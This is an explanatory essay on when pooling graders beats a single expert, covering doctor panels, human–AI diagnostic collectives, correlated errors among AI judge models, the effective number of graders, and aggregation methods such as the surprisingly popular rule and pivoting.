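In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors to study when a group of doctors outperforms its best member. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, this happens only when the doctors are similarly accurate. If their accuracy differs too much, the group does worse than its best member. This held for groups of different sizes, whether they followed the majority or their most confident member.

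Suppose one grader is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the three is right 86% of the time, better than any of them alone. If the two weaker graders are each right only 60% of the time, the majority falls to 74%, because they can outvote the stronger one. The majority matches the stronger grader's accuracy when the weaker two are each right 67% of the time, the point at which their log-odds weights together equal the stronger grader's.

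Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, measured how similar the members of a group need to be. Chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists checked images of the lower back for signs of serious disease. Thirteen of them read 300 X-rays, and 14 read MRI scans. The researchers scored each reader with Youden's index:

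J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images the reader marks as abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal images the reader marks as normal. A perfect reader has a J of 1, and one who guesses has a J of 0. For every possible group of three readers, the researchers used 70% of the images to identify the best reader and measure the average difference in J between members. They then compared that reader with the group's majority decision on the other 30%.

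The majority tended to beat the best reader when the average difference was below about 0.17 and to lose when it was larger. The worked example above breaks even at nearly the same point. If graders are equally good at recognizing sound and faulty answers, accuracies of 80%, 67% and 67% correspond to J values of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.33, an average difference of 0.18. The match is partly luck, because real readers' mistakes are correlated and the break-even point shifts with the best reader's accuracy.

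Even the groups that did worse than their best member usually did better than their average member. In every simulated group for which the researchers made this second comparison, the majority had a higher J than the members' average. An evaluator who doesn't know which grader is best should therefore pool them. If one grader tests far better than the rest, the evaluator can rely on that grader alone or look for others of similar ability to form a select crowd. The MRI results deserve less weight than the X-ray results because the MRI reference answers came only from a panel of experts, while for the X-rays the researchers also used clinical findings and further scans.

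### Cases that mislead most doctors

A group can do better on average and still do worse on particular cases. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) pooled the diagnoses of British general practitioners from two earlier experiments. In one, doctors diagnosed nine patients from written descriptions. In the other, 30 doctors questioned actors who played 12 patients. The doctors had to ask for any examination or test result they wanted. Every case included at least one finding that pointed strongly to a single diagnosis, but a doctor might not ask for it.

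The group's answer was the most common diagnosis among three to nine doctors. On the written cases, a doctor working without computer help was right 63% of the time, and pooling improved accuracy on eight of the nine cases. With the actors, a single doctor was right only 48% of the time, and pooling raised average accuracy but lowered it on five of the 12 cases. Pooling generally did worse on harder cases, and it reduced accuracy whenever more doctors chose a particular wrong diagnosis than the right one. Letting the most confident or the most senior doctor decide was no better in either experiment.

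Diagnostic software reduced this problem. In some consultations, it showed the doctor a list of possible diagnoses at the start, before the doctor had formed a firm opinion. With the actors, this raised individual accuracy from 48% to 57%, and pooling then lowered accuracy on only two of the 12 cases. Software alone raised accuracy more than pooling alone did, and accuracy was highest with both. A list of possible faults might similarly help a grading panel by making graders consider errors that most of them would otherwise overlook. But like Farrow's rubrics, it would leave out errors that its writer didn't foresee.

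### Groups of physicians and AI models

An evaluator can add graders who make different mistakes instead of adding more doctors. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project and 40,762 physicians' answers to them. They also had five AI models each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case. They merged the lists with the 1/n rule, weighting each model by its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The physicians all shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

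Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models together beat 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still made every model more accurate. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The combination worked because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. The AI's list omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to correct the first. This may also be why larger groups of AI programs stopped improving in the Metaculus forecasting contest.

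The size of these gains is out of date because the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Physicians helped the most accurate of the five models least, so they would probably add less to a current one. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may have left out very easy and very difficult cases.

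Merging separate answers is different from giving a doctor an AI assistant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so the physicians with access made little use of its abilities.

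*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came before theirs and 82% when it came after, compared with 75% for those who used traditional resources. Getting independent opinions first may therefore work better than just giving doctors access to a model, although the two trials used different AI systems. Clinicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone in either trial, and the AI alone averaged 90% in the later one. A clinician who makes the final decision can override a correct AI answer, whereas in Zöller's merged lists a physician's answer only added points to some diagnoses.

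### Evidence from real patients

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, actors playing patients, and test images. Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019), in *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, searched for studies that combined doctors' opinions on decisions more complex than whether a scan or tissue sample looks abnormal. They found only 15, eight of which involved real patients. The studies' methods and outcomes varied too much to show how well pooling works across settings.

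Khoong, Nouri and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Diagnostic Recommendations from Individual Physicians versus the Collective Intelligence*, used real cases that doctors had referred to specialists at one institution. Other physicians recommended what to do next, and a platform pooled their advice. The pooled recommendations were more appropriate than those of most individual physicians, but some included unsuitable tests or treatments that could have caused harm. The study used the specialists' recommendations as the reference answers, so the pooled physicians could at best match the specialists.

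*Evaluation of a Health Information Technology–Enabled Collective Intelligence Platform to Improve Diagnosis* is the protocol for a randomized trial in routine patients who don't yet have a confirmed diagnosis. Their doctors receive the merged opinions of at least five other clinicians within 80 hours. Each patient's own doctor still makes the diagnosis, so the benefit will depend on how accurate the advice is and whether doctors follow it when it's good.

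## Whether graders make the same mistakes

Adding doctors beyond about ten barely improved readings of mammograms and skin lesions, apparently because many doctors misread the same images. The more often graders make the same mistakes, the more of them it takes to replace an expert, and in some cases no number may be enough.

### How many graders match one expert?

Suppose an expert's expected squared error is E. By the formula for averaged scores, n graders with a shared error of b and a typical random error of σ do at least as well as the expert when

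b² + σ²/n ≤ E

Solving for n gives the break-even panel size:

n ≥ σ² / (E − b²)

A group of graders can match the expert only if b² is smaller than E. Suppose graders score AI-written legal memos out of 10 with a typical random error of 1.5 points, and an expert's typical error is about two thirds of a point (E = 0.45). If the graders share an error of 0.5 points, matching the expert takes 2.25 / (0.45 − 0.25) = 11.25 graders, which rounds up to twelve. If they share an error of 0.7 points, b² is 0.49, and no number of graders can match the expert.

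| Error the graders share | Graders needed to match the expert |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 25 |
| 0.65 | 82 |
| 0.7 | No number is enough |

The number of graders needed rises steeply as their shared error approaches the limit. An evaluator who believes the shared error is 0.5 points when it is really 0.65 will hire 12 graders when 82 are needed.

The number of experts being replaced also matters. If an expert's error is entirely random, averaging two experts halves the squared error to 0.225. Averaging graders who share an error of 0.5 points can't reduce the squared error below 0.25, so twelve of them can replace one expert, but adding more will never make them as accurate as two experts.

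If graders score every memo half a point too high, the evaluator can subtract half a point. But shared error usually varies from item to item. Graders might overrate memos that cite many cases and underrate those that rest on a little-known statute. Then b² is the average squared shared error across the items, and adjusting every score by the same amount does not remove it.

### Trap items

When graders choose verdicts, shared error shows up as trap items, which most of them get wrong. Suppose each grader is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which are traps, for an average of 70%. If each grader were right 70% of the time on every item, a majority vote of nine would be right 90% of the time by Condorcet's formula. With traps, the majority is right on 98% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the traps, or about 80% overall.

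Adding graders doesn't improve the panel's overall accuracy. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary items and zero on traps, so overall it stays at about 80%, the share of items that are not traps.

Traps also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. If each of the nine graders had a 70% chance of being right on every item, only about one unanimous verdict in 2,000 would be wrong. With the traps, about 7% are wrong. An evaluator who knows only that the graders average 70% can't tell which error rate to expect.

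### The effective number of graders

Error correlation measures how far two graders tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. It leads to a simple measure of what a panel is worth. A single grader's squared error is b² + σ², and the part two graders have in common is b², so their error correlation is

ρ = b² / (b² + σ²)

Substituting this into the formula for the average of k graders gives an expected squared error of (b² + σ²) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. Fully independent graders with the same individual error would have needed only this many members to do as well:

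effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. The twelve memo graders above have an error correlation of 0.1, so they are equivalent to 5.7 independent graders, and a thousand of them would be equivalent to just under ten.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 25 graders | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5 |
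| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), a study of decision makers who consult several experts whose errors are related. Clemen and Winkler called the upper limits on the experts' combined value "remarkably low".

The formula assumes that all graders are equally accurate and that every pair has the same error correlation. It is exact for averaged scores but only approximate for majority votes. The trap items above produce an error correlation of 0.19, which implies that a panel of any size is worth at most about five independent graders. Five independent graders, each right 70% of the time, would reach 84% by majority vote, but the panel facing traps never gets past 81%.

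### The case for AI juries

Evaluators increasingly use AI models when they want many moderately qualified graders. AI judges are also convenient for studying shared error, because every judge can grade every item at little cost.

The case for using several models as judges was that models from different companies would make different mistakes. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) pooled the verdicts of three small models, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared this jury with GPT-4, then the usual judge, on deciding whether a response contained the reference answer to a factual question. On one set of questions, the jury's kappa with human annotators was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63. The jury's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the public's than GPT-4's was, and the jury cost less than a seventh as much.

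The jury was also less prone to favoring any one company's models. But it barely beat its best member, Haiku, which alone had kappas of 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 on the three sets of simple factual questions, compared with the jury's 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. The result supports replacing one expensive judge with cheaper ones on an easy matching task, but it doesn't show that the three models' mistakes were independent.

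*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on a much larger scale. One data set covered 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second data set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

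Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Some of this agreement may be harmless. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for choosing the true answer. But an evaluator who uses a model as a judge can't count on a rival company's model to catch its mistakes.

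Kim and colleagues also had each judge model grade other models using its own answers as the answer key. The judges marked wrong answers correct when they matched their own and marked right answers wrong when they didn't, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) calculated how many independent graders a panel of AI judges is equivalent to. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two data sets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, they chose which of two explanations better fits a situation. For every item, 100 people had already chosen an answer, and Kohli used their most common choice as the reference answer.

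On 1,000 items from the first data set, MNLI, the judges' error correlation averaged 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five are equivalent to 1.96. Adding more similar judges would not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

| Data set | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent | Effective number of judges |
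|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The independent figures come from a simulation in which the judges erred independently of one another. Each judge kept its own error rates, including higher ones on items that divided people more. This shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

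All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. An evaluator who sends only split decisions to a specialist would miss these errors.

Using models from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, their errors became more alike and the effective number fell to 1.94.

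### Why better voting rules barely helped

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes. The Dawid-Skene method, which needs no reference answers, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires reference answers, scored 72.2%. Across four data sets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on one data set but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

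On 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, every judge was wrong, so no weighting could have produced the right answer. On many others, a minority was right, but weights help only if the same judges tend to be right whenever the panel splits. The judges' error rates all lay between 28% and 36%, so none was accurate enough to be given the weight to outvote several others. The Dawid-Skene method also treats agreement between judges as evidence of accuracy, even when they agree on a wrong answer.

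A majority vote can lose correct answers that some voters gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60–40 split, as well as two to four people drawn at random. Very little of the panel's error was a constant lean towards particular answers, so a fixed correction would not have removed much of it.

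Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models as judges and found that replacing one or two of them helped a little. The best swaps raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Of the swaps that raised accuracy, the ones that made the judges' errors most varied brought in models ranked 15th or lower and gained 0.1 to 1.1 points. Replacing a top model with a weaker one could still help because the top models largely duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose the swaps and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain is likely to be smaller on new ones.

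### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent graders, about twice as many as panels of AI judges on the same tasks. If that is right, a panel of moderately qualified people has an advantage over a panel of AI models. But Kohli made the estimate by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 that people had given to each item, as if annotators were interchangeable, and did not observe a real panel. Members of a real panel who trained together, or who all learned the same rule of thumb, could make the same mistakes much more often.

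A larger problem is that the same 100 people supplied the reference answers. If most people make the same mistake on an item, their mistake becomes the reference answer, and anyone who avoids it is marked wrong. In the trap-item example above, nine graders have an error correlation of 0.19 and are worth 3.6 independent graders. If the majority answer of a large crowd of such graders were used as the reference, it would be wrong on every trap, and the graders would seem to be right on 70% of traps instead of 30%. Their apparent error correlation would fall to 0.01, and the nine would seem to be worth 8.4 independent graders.

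This problem affects the AI judges' figures too. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people chose the judges' answer, and on 22 of those items no answer got even half the votes. Some of these "errors" may be different readings of an ambiguous sentence, but ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, which tests whether judges can choose the better of two AI responses and didn't use these 100 people's votes to determine the correct choices.

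The evidence that AI judges make many of the same mistakes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people don't. None of these tasks requires expert knowledge, and most of the models Kohli tested are now well behind the best ones. Newer models are more accurate, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the errors these models still make to be more varied.

### Accuracy or independence?

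An evaluator who adds a second grader can look for someone more accurate or someone whose mistakes are different. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps compare the two. If graders accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose two graders each accept 30% of faulty answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The share of faulty answers that both accept is about 17%. That share falls to about 14% if the correlation is 0.26, and to about 13% if the correlation stays at 0.36 but each grader accepts only 25% of faulty answers.

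Gorbett and colleagues found much the same trade-off in 15 AI models. In one test, they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 on average), but both models in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%). With another kind of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Diversity among graders is valuable, but adding a different grader may not help if that grader is also less accurate.

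### Where shared errors come from

Graders make the same mistakes when they have learned the same things or have all missed the same exception to a rule. AI models are trained on overlapping text, so an error that is common on the internet can turn up in all of them.

Graders can also rely on the same evidence. If they all check a claim against the same web page and the page is wrong, the panel has in effect consulted one source. Resnick's lay fact-checkers who reviewed the same links probably had this problem.

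Features of an answer unrelated to its quality can sway a whole panel. *JABER* (2026) notes that an answer's length and position can influence AI judges. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards one of the two positions on RewardBench, even though their instructions warned against it. People may similarly give too much credit to fluent prose or a long list of references. This is a serious risk with AI output, because a model can produce an answer that looks expert whether or not it is right.

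When instructions are unclear, graders fill the gaps with the same assumptions. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) treats human coders' errors as independent when they come from inattention rather than the content of the text. It argues that independence is more plausible when there are clear rules for classifying each kind of text. A precise rule can therefore turn some shared misreadings into random slips, which pooling removes, as long as the rule is right.

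Discussion before voting can also spread a mistake. Suppose nine graders would each be right 70% of the time on their own. If four of them adopt the first speaker's verdict, that person controls five of the nine votes, and the panel is right 70% of the time instead of the 90% it would reach if all nine judged independently. Discussion can also help, since a grader who has found a real fault can explain it to the others. An evaluator can keep the verdicts independent and still let graders share the faults they found by collecting each verdict before anyone talks.

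### Specialists share errors too

Most of these causes apply to specialists at least as strongly. They read the same journals, attend the same conferences and often know one another's opinions. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected earlier findings that experts' judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

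These correlations are between judgments rather than errors, so they don't belong in the formula for the effective number of graders. Accurate experts agree partly because their judgments are all close to the truth. Broomell and Budescu calculated the correlation between experts that accuracy alone would require, which was no more than 0.5 in their examples. They concluded that accuracy is not the main reason experts agree so closely.

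In 1978, Robin Hogarth published a formula that uses the correlations between people's judgments to estimate how much averaging them improves accuracy. In one study, 13 managers and salespeople at Time magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast the magazine's advertising sales, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By Hogarth's formula, the average of all 13 forecasts should correlate with actual sales 1.26 times as strongly as a typical individual's forecasts do. Averaging the forecasts of an unlimited number of similar colleagues would raise that only to 1.29.

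To find out what makes experts agree, Broomell and Budescu built a mathematical model in which each expert weights and combines several pieces of evidence. Agreement depended most on how closely the pieces of evidence were related, and much less on how the experts weighted them. They tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated players' value from a few statistics. The experts' judgments had an average correlation of 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most and 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least. The groups had only three to five people each, but the model's predictions were off by no more than 0.08.

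If this carries over to grading, hiring specialists from rival schools of thought may add less independence than expected when they all read the same evidence. Giving them different evidence would help more. For example, one could check an AI's calculations while another compares its claims with the literature. The model leaves out the main reason to hire a specialist, which is that the specialist may know something the other graders don't, because it treats all the experts as seeing the same information.

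Adding a second specialist also helps less when the two tend to miss the same faults. If each misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time, according to Gorbett's formula.

### Measuring shared error

An evaluator can measure error correlation by having every grader judge the same items with known answers. Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items. AI judges can easily grade that many, but nine people who spend an hour on each of 200 items would need 1,800 hours in total. Evaluators who use human graders will usually have to work from a rougher estimate.

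Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no reference answers. The evaluator writes pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and has graders judge each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two graders both accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests of AI models' written verdicts, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't expose graders who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as a panel might if all its members had learned the same wrong dose.

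## Whether a correct minority can be recovered

Pooling can't fix a mistake that every grader makes, but on many misleading items a few graders get the answer right. If only two graders in ten know that a patient with failing kidneys needs half the usual dose, a majority vote approves the wrong dose by eight to two. Weighting votes by past accuracy might correct the result, but only if the evaluator has a record of which graders tend to be right. Without that record, the evaluator needs some sign in the responses to this one question that the two know something the eight don't.

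### Why confidence is a poor guide

One option is to ask graders how confident they are and give confident votes more weight. This lets a correct minority win only if its members are far more confident than everyone else. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, use the example of Reno, Nevada, which lies west of Los Angeles although most people assume the opposite. Suppose 30% of people know this and rate their confidence at 4.5 out of 5, while the other 70% rate theirs at 3.5. The wrong answer still wins, 2.45 (0.7 × 3.5) to 1.35 (0.3 × 4.5). For the right answer to win, the 30% would need an average confidence above 8, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

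People who know the answer may not be more confident than people who don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. The two sides were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence still gave the wrong answer. Someone who has never heard that Harrisburg is the capital has no particular reason to doubt that it's Philadelphia.

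### Comparing votes with predictions

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking people about each other instead. Their surprisingly popular method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicts:

1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person to predict what share of the others will give each answer.
3. Average everyone's predictions.
4. Choose the answer whose actual share of the votes is higher than its average predicted share.

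On the Philadelphia question, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree. People who said no could see why others would be fooled, so they also expected mostly yes votes. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than its actual share, and the method correctly chose no. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) gives the figures for a similar question in the same data. When people were asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state, 68% said yes, but the average prediction was 89%. The correct answer, no, got 32% of the votes, compared with a predicted 11%.

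The method can also select the majority's answer. Most people correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the share who said so was larger than the group had predicted, so the method kept that answer.

Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by imagining that the toss of a biased coin decides each person's vote. In the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, the coin lands on yes 60% of the time. In an imaginary world where it is the capital, the coin lands on yes 90% of the time. Most people vote yes in both worlds, so a majority for yes doesn't show which world is real.

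People know both percentages but not which coin is in use. Someone who thinks there is a probability q that Philadelphia is the capital should therefore predict

share of yes votes = 90% × q + 60% × (1 − q)

The predicted share of "yes" votes is above 60% unless q is zero. Suppose "yes" voters put q at two thirds and "no" voters put it at one quarter. They predict 80% and 67.5% respectively, and because 60% of people vote "yes", the average prediction is 75%. The actual share is only 60%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would vote "yes", the average prediction would be lower, and the method would choose "yes".

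### Why votes and confidence can't be enough

Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule can reliably find the right answer from votes and confidence alone, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They constructed idealized versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions that produce the same votes and confidence but have opposite answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
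| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share who would vote yes if the other answer were correct | 95% | 17% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

A rule that uses only the votes and the confidence ratings must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. People's predictions of the vote distinguish the two questions, because "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted on Philadelphia and more than predicted on Columbia.

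With two options, the surprisingly popular method is certain to choose the correct answer in this model if the panel is infinitely large and everyone reasons perfectly. Everyone must also know how the votes would split if each answer were correct, and people's private evidence must be independent given the correct answer. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this result doesn't require each voter to be right more than half the time. With more than two options, the calculation is more complicated and also assumes that people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than people who choose a different one do.

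The proof works because the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes in the world where it is correct than it would in the world where it isn't. Each person's prediction of that share is a mixture of the two, so the average prediction for the correct answer is lower than its actual share.

No real panel fully meets these conditions, but some departures do little harm. The method still chooses the same answer if people predict only the vote they would expect in the world they think more likely. If some people can't make a prediction and guess 50–50, the result moves closer to the majority's. If everyone does, the method returns the majority answer, as the economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. More fundamentally, the panel's evidence has to point to the truth, because the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong.

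### Capitals, skin lesions and art prices

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

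The gains were largest on state capitals, where the method made 48% fewer errors than the majority. These questions suit the method unusually well because they were about whether a state's largest city was its capital, and people who know that it isn't can easily guess why others will say yes.

On 80 general-knowledge questions, the method made only 14% fewer errors, even though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the majority would get about half of them wrong. The 39 online workers who answered apparently had little idea what other people would say. Their average prediction was close to an even split, between 40% and 60%, on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The method rarely overrules the majority when predictions are this close to even.

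In one of two studies that used professionals, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged from pictures whether biopsied skin lesions were malignant, and predicted how other dermatologists' verdicts would split. The surprisingly popular verdicts agreed with the biopsies better than the majority verdicts did, as measured by kappa, so the method can help even when everyone on the panel is a specialist.

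In the other study, 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students with no training in art estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance of doing so. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly guessed low when unsure, so the vote counted that shared knowledge 20 times. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by calling a work expensive even when only about 25% of the panel thought it was.

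The method in effect sets a quorum, like the one Wolf and colleagues used for mammograms. They needed cases with known answers to find a good threshold, but this method derives one for each item from the graders' own predictions. This matters for AI output if graders learn that most of a system's answers are sound and start to pass anything they are unsure about.

### Football, elections and basketball

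The method has done less well at predicting events. Lee and colleagues had 100 online workers pick the winners of each week's games in the 2017–18 season of the National Football League (NFL) and predict how many others would agree. They then used only the answers from workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week. They first reported the surprisingly popular method got 174 of the 256 games right, slightly more than the majority's 172.5 (ties count as half). In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*, they corrected a coding error and lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the majority's. When they included all the workers, the method did much worse.

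The method can go wrong when it relies on a small gap between votes and predictions. For one game in the corrected data, 22% of the panel picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, while panelists had predicted, on average, that 20% would. The method therefore overruled the other 78% and chose the Browns, but the Steelers won. In a panel of 18, one vote shifts the result by more than five percentage points, so a two-point gap means very little.

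Rutchick and colleagues ran three similar studies but also tested people's knowledge with a quiz. The table shows how many outcomes each method predicted correctly.

| Panel | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| Students with high quiz scores | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
| Online workers, 110 US election races | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
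| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Workers with high quiz scores | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
| Mostly basketball fans, 465 games | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

Among all students, the surprisingly popular method did worse than a majority vote (51.4% against 53.9%). Among students who scored in the top fifth on the football quiz, it did slightly better (60.2% against 59.0%). It also came first among workers who scored well on the politics quiz and among the basketball fans, who knew far more about the sport than a typical student. Each lead is small enough to be luck, and Rutchick and colleagues called their findings inconclusive, but the pattern fits the theory.

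The method can only recover knowledge that someone on the panel already has. If few students know much about football, the gap between their votes and their predictions is mostly noise, and the method will sometimes overrule the majority for no good reason. Self-rated knowledge was no substitute for the quiz. On the elections, the method did worst among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Better information also mattered more than the voting rule, since FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat all of these panels.

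However, small studies can easily miss a real benefit. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations with 30 ideal respondents and 50 questions, the method's lead over the majority was statistically significant only about 40% of the time. Sports results are also an unfavorable test, because often nobody can know who will win. Judging a false step in a proof is more like answering a question about a state capital, because a grader can already know that the step is false.

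### Scores, experts and rankings

The same idea works for numerical scores. Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019) describes pivoting, a method in which people give their own estimate and guess the average of everyone else's. Suppose an AI-written report deserves 60 out of 100, but its fluent prose gives every grader a first impression of 80. Each grader also checks the report privately, and these checks average 60. Graders weight the first impression and their own check equally, so their scores average 70.

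When graders guess the others' average, they assume everyone had the same first impression. They don't know what the others' checks showed, so they use their own score as the best estimate of that. The guesses therefore average 75, halfway between the first impression of 80 and the average score of 70. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average score away from the average guess by the gap between them, here from 70 to 65. This removes half of the shared error. Removing all of it would require knowing how much weight the graders gave to the first impression.

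In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports three experiments, two on real-world forecasts, suggesting that this simple version can significantly outperform a plain average. In an experiment on estimating a coin's bias, Palley and Soll found that it helped most when the true value was near the middle of the scale and less near either end. If that holds for graders, it would help least with very good and very bad answers. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes a stronger correction.

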